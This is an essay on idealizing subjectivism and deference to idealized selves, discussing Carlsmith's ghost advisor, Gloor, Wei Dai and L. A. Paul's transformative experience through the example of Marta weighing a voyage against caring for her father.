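Carlsmith sometimes imagines consulting a much humbler advisor, a ghost version of himself. The ghost can leave his body and go anywhere in space and time, with unlimited patience. It can change one detail of history and watch what follows, and nothing it does has moral significance. But it works alone, can't alter its own mind, and isn't much cleverer than Carlsmith. He trusts it partly because these limits make him feel he knows what he is dealing with. Other people's lives remain vivid to the ghost when Carlsmith has half forgotten them. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

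Marta's ghost could watch her father on an ordinary Tuesday in the second winter of the voyage, then watch the same Tuesday as it would have gone if Marta had stayed home. It could also find out what became of her research. This information would be extremely useful, but the ghost's point of view isn't neutral.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked whether the ghost would inherit his desire for status. Carlsmith replied that it would begin by wanting status as much as he does, but that looking at the whole world tends to make it care less about what happens to Joe in particular. The reader didn't see why he should imagine his own ideal self this way. This is a fair objection to making the ghost a standard, since someone who looks at the whole of history may also come to care less about one old man. It is less serious if the ghost is only an advisor, because Marta can allow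 for its detachment.

Carlsmith then removes the restrictions. The ghost can now copy itself, use any technology in a separate realm, and consult past, future, and merely possible people. Some copies can try out new kinds of mind while many others watch for trouble. The ghosts can found a civilization or build a galaxy brain, and when they finish, they report what they value.

At first Carlsmith would readily defer to the ghosts. As they become stranger, he still wishes them well but trusts them less, until he can't tell whether they have gone wrong or what going wrong would mean. If he had to give a verdict then, he thinks he would be creating an answer more than discovering one. This loss of trust seems reasonable. The early ghosts differ from him mainly in what they know, which gives him a reason to listen. The later ones may also want different things, and he can no longer follow their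 explanations.

Another reader suggested keeping the ghosts safe by having a supervising copy lock some explorers in a room while they followed a dangerous line of thought. The supervisor would read their conclusions only if they all passed a lie-detector test while denying that they had met any corrupting idea. This would catch explorers who knew that an idea had corrupted them, but not someone converted by the novel, who would sincerely believe it had shown him the truth. The supervisor would do better to ask the explorers whether they still care about the things he cares about, though then he would also reject anyone who had changed for good reasons.

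A third reader objected that different ghosts, and different ways of consulting them, lead to different decisions, and that a person's own history always influences which ghosts she chooses. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't meant the ghosts to solve the problem of disagreement. He thinks taking responsibility for the decision helps, because a person then no longer needs one particular group of ghosts to define the right answer.

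### How cautiously to reflect

Gloor suggested protecting firm convictions while reflecting on less certain matters. In his longer discussion, he compares this conservative approach with an open-minded one, in which a person learns as much as she can before forming any convictions. She still has to decide whom to talk to, what to read first and whether to alter her own mind, so the open-minded approach may be less safe than it seems. Gloor asks why someone who can be trusted with those decisions can't also be trusted to form other convictions now. His question applies to Marta, who has far more practice caring for her father than designing experiments on copies of herself.

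A commenter on Gloor's post found this risky. He was confused about consciousness and other deep questions, and hoped that technology would one day make him more intelligent. He couldn't see how to form a conviction that a later argument wouldn't overturn, unless he avoided such arguments, and avoiding them might damage his other beliefs. Gloor answered that having a conviction just means being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people with convictions sometimes change their minds anyway. He too would wait before forming convictions about consciousness. But people have to decide now how far to devote their lives to others, and he doesn't think the difficulty of that decision has much to do with future discoveries.

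Gloor also worries about the conditions in which an ideal self reflects. If she has unlimited time, the outside world presumably has to pause, so nobody falls ill or goes hungry while she thinks. He quotes Nate Soares on the desperation of someone who would gladly spend their life on the world's hundredth biggest problem but can't, because ninety-nine others are bigger. Gloor thinks such desperation leads some people to organize their lives around doing good.

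Without it, Gloor suggests, reflection might feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel one had always meant to. A person might come to see herself as keeping plans for a future utopia on track rather than tackling present dangers. He leaves open whether this would be a change for the worse.

For Marta, the pause would remove much of what makes her decision hard. Her ideal self would know that her father is frail, but he wouldn't get any frailer while she thought, and she would never hear him struggling on the stairs. After a few centuries she might find the research more absorbing. An idealizer could say her judgment was better because it was calmer. Marta might equally think that her sense of urgency was appropriate, and give less weight to a self who had lost it. She could instead consult a self who reflected while time passed as usual, but that self would have less time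 to think.

### Idealization as a stopgap

The reader who asked about status also suggested that idealizing subjectivism might be an "interim meta-ethics" until people discover what morality really is. He is apparently Wei Dai, since he refers to the positions in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* as his own. Those positions range from the view that most intelligent beings share similar preferences, because there are facts about what to prefer, to the view that there are no normative facts. Dai compares idealizing subjectivism to the idea that you should believe whatever an idealized version of you would believe about mathematics. He says that idea isn't very attractive now, but might have been a good stopgap when people were more confused about mathematics.

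Carlsmith once reasoned similarly. If values are independent of us and idealized people always find them, deferring to one's ideal self leads to the truth. If idealized people sometimes miss them, deferring is still the best anyone can do. If the ideal self's attitudes determine what is valuable, deferring is right by definition. But he came to doubt that "just do your idealization procedure" is a well-defined instruction. He also found that views about the nature of value affect so many other questions that he wanted to work out which view was most likely.

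Dai remained more agnostic about realism than Carlsmith. Carlsmith counts it against realism that realists can't explain how we could know about independent values, but Dai thinks humans may not be clever enough to have found the explanation yet. If Dai is right, a person has some reason to avoid changing herself so much that she could no longer recognize an important discovery about value. But Marta still wouldn't know which procedure to use in the meantime. If two procedures give different answers, a realist can ask which is more likely to find the truth, while a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth to find. Marta can't follow both approaches by staying neutral between realism and subjectivism.

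### Experiences that change what people want

Sometimes a person can become better informed only by becoming rather different. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could learn only by having it and changes what she cares about. Her example is an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, including a friend who knows you well and used to be disgusted by the idea of drinking blood. He says you have to become a vampire to understand. Paul wonders whether becoming vampires has twisted their desires.

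Galaxy Joe's advice is like the friend's, and it may be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a transformation is equally likely to be good or corrupting by the standards of the person considering it. Suppose also that 95 per cent of those who undergo a good one are glad afterwards, as are 90 per cent of those who undergo a corrupting one, because it changes what they are glad about. If she meets a satisfied convert, the probability that the transformation is good rises only from 50 to about 51 per cent (0.95 divided by 1.85). If she meets one who regrets it, the probability falls to about 33 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.15). She should listen especially carefully to converts with regrets.

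Paul's real-life examples include emigrating, joining the army and having a child. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* that it isn't rational to choose either parenthood or childlessness based on what you think having a child would be like for you.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies. Elizabeth Harman thinks that caring for a much younger sibling provides some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could imagine it by building on the experience of babysitting. Sarah Moss, who is more sympathetic to Paul, argues that statistics about other people don't give you knowledge of your own chances unless you can rule out belonging to a group with different odds. For example, if 70 per cent of the ship's former crew would go again, Marta still needs to know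 how many of those who left a frail parent at home would.

Paul allows that someone can choose a transformative experience to discover what it will be like and who she will become. Marta could go to sea for that reason, but she might also make such a discovery by looking after her father for two years.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes being transformed by something that happens after a choice from being transformed by the choice itself. She doubts that cases like Paul's, in which a later experience changes the person, are a problem for standard approaches to rational choice. Marta's ghost could at least warn her how life at sea would change her. If her own commitment would change her, the ghost could describe the result, but she would still have to decide whether to commit.

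### Taking advice about the ship

Suppose Marta can consult two idealized selves before her ship sails. One has rested for a month and read her contract carefully, and she points out that it doesn't pay for a flight home in an emergency. The other is a ghost who has watched the futures in which Marta sails and in which she stays, and she reports that Marta's father will fall on the stairs in the second winter unless somebody fits a handrail. Marta should save for the flight and fit the handrail whether these selves determine what is valuable for her or only advise her, because she already wants to be able to reach her father and doesn't want him to fall.

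The ghost adds that, having watched everything, she would go to sea. If the ghost's preference constitutes what is valuable for Marta, staying would be a mistake. If the ghost is only an advisor, Marta can ask for her reasons, and might learn that her father gets on better with her sister than anyone expected, which could change her mind. But if the ghost says only that two years look short beside the whole of history, Marta can reply that they don't look short to her or her father, and stay at home without having to prove that the ghost has made an error.

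The third advisor is a galaxy Marta, who recommends spending the two years arranging pebbles on a beach, for reasons she can't explain. Marta ought to follow this advice if full information determines what is valuable for her, but she can decline if she is free to choose how far to defer. But suppose galaxy Marta had told her not to board the ship, again without explanation. Marta would do well to obey on either view, because the most likely reasons for the warning, such as a fire or a storm, are ones she would accept at once.

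The two views also differ about when Marta can stop asking. If the rested self says she should stay and the ghost says she should go, an idealizer who wants a single answer has to work out which of them is more ideal, or look for another self to settle it. On the other view, Marta can stop when she decides she has heard enough.

A person could abuse this freedom by dismissing every advisor who disagreed with him. Marta can guard against this by deciding what to trust each advisor about before she hears the answers. For example, she might agree to believe the ghost about how her father will cope without her, but decide for herself how much his company is worth.
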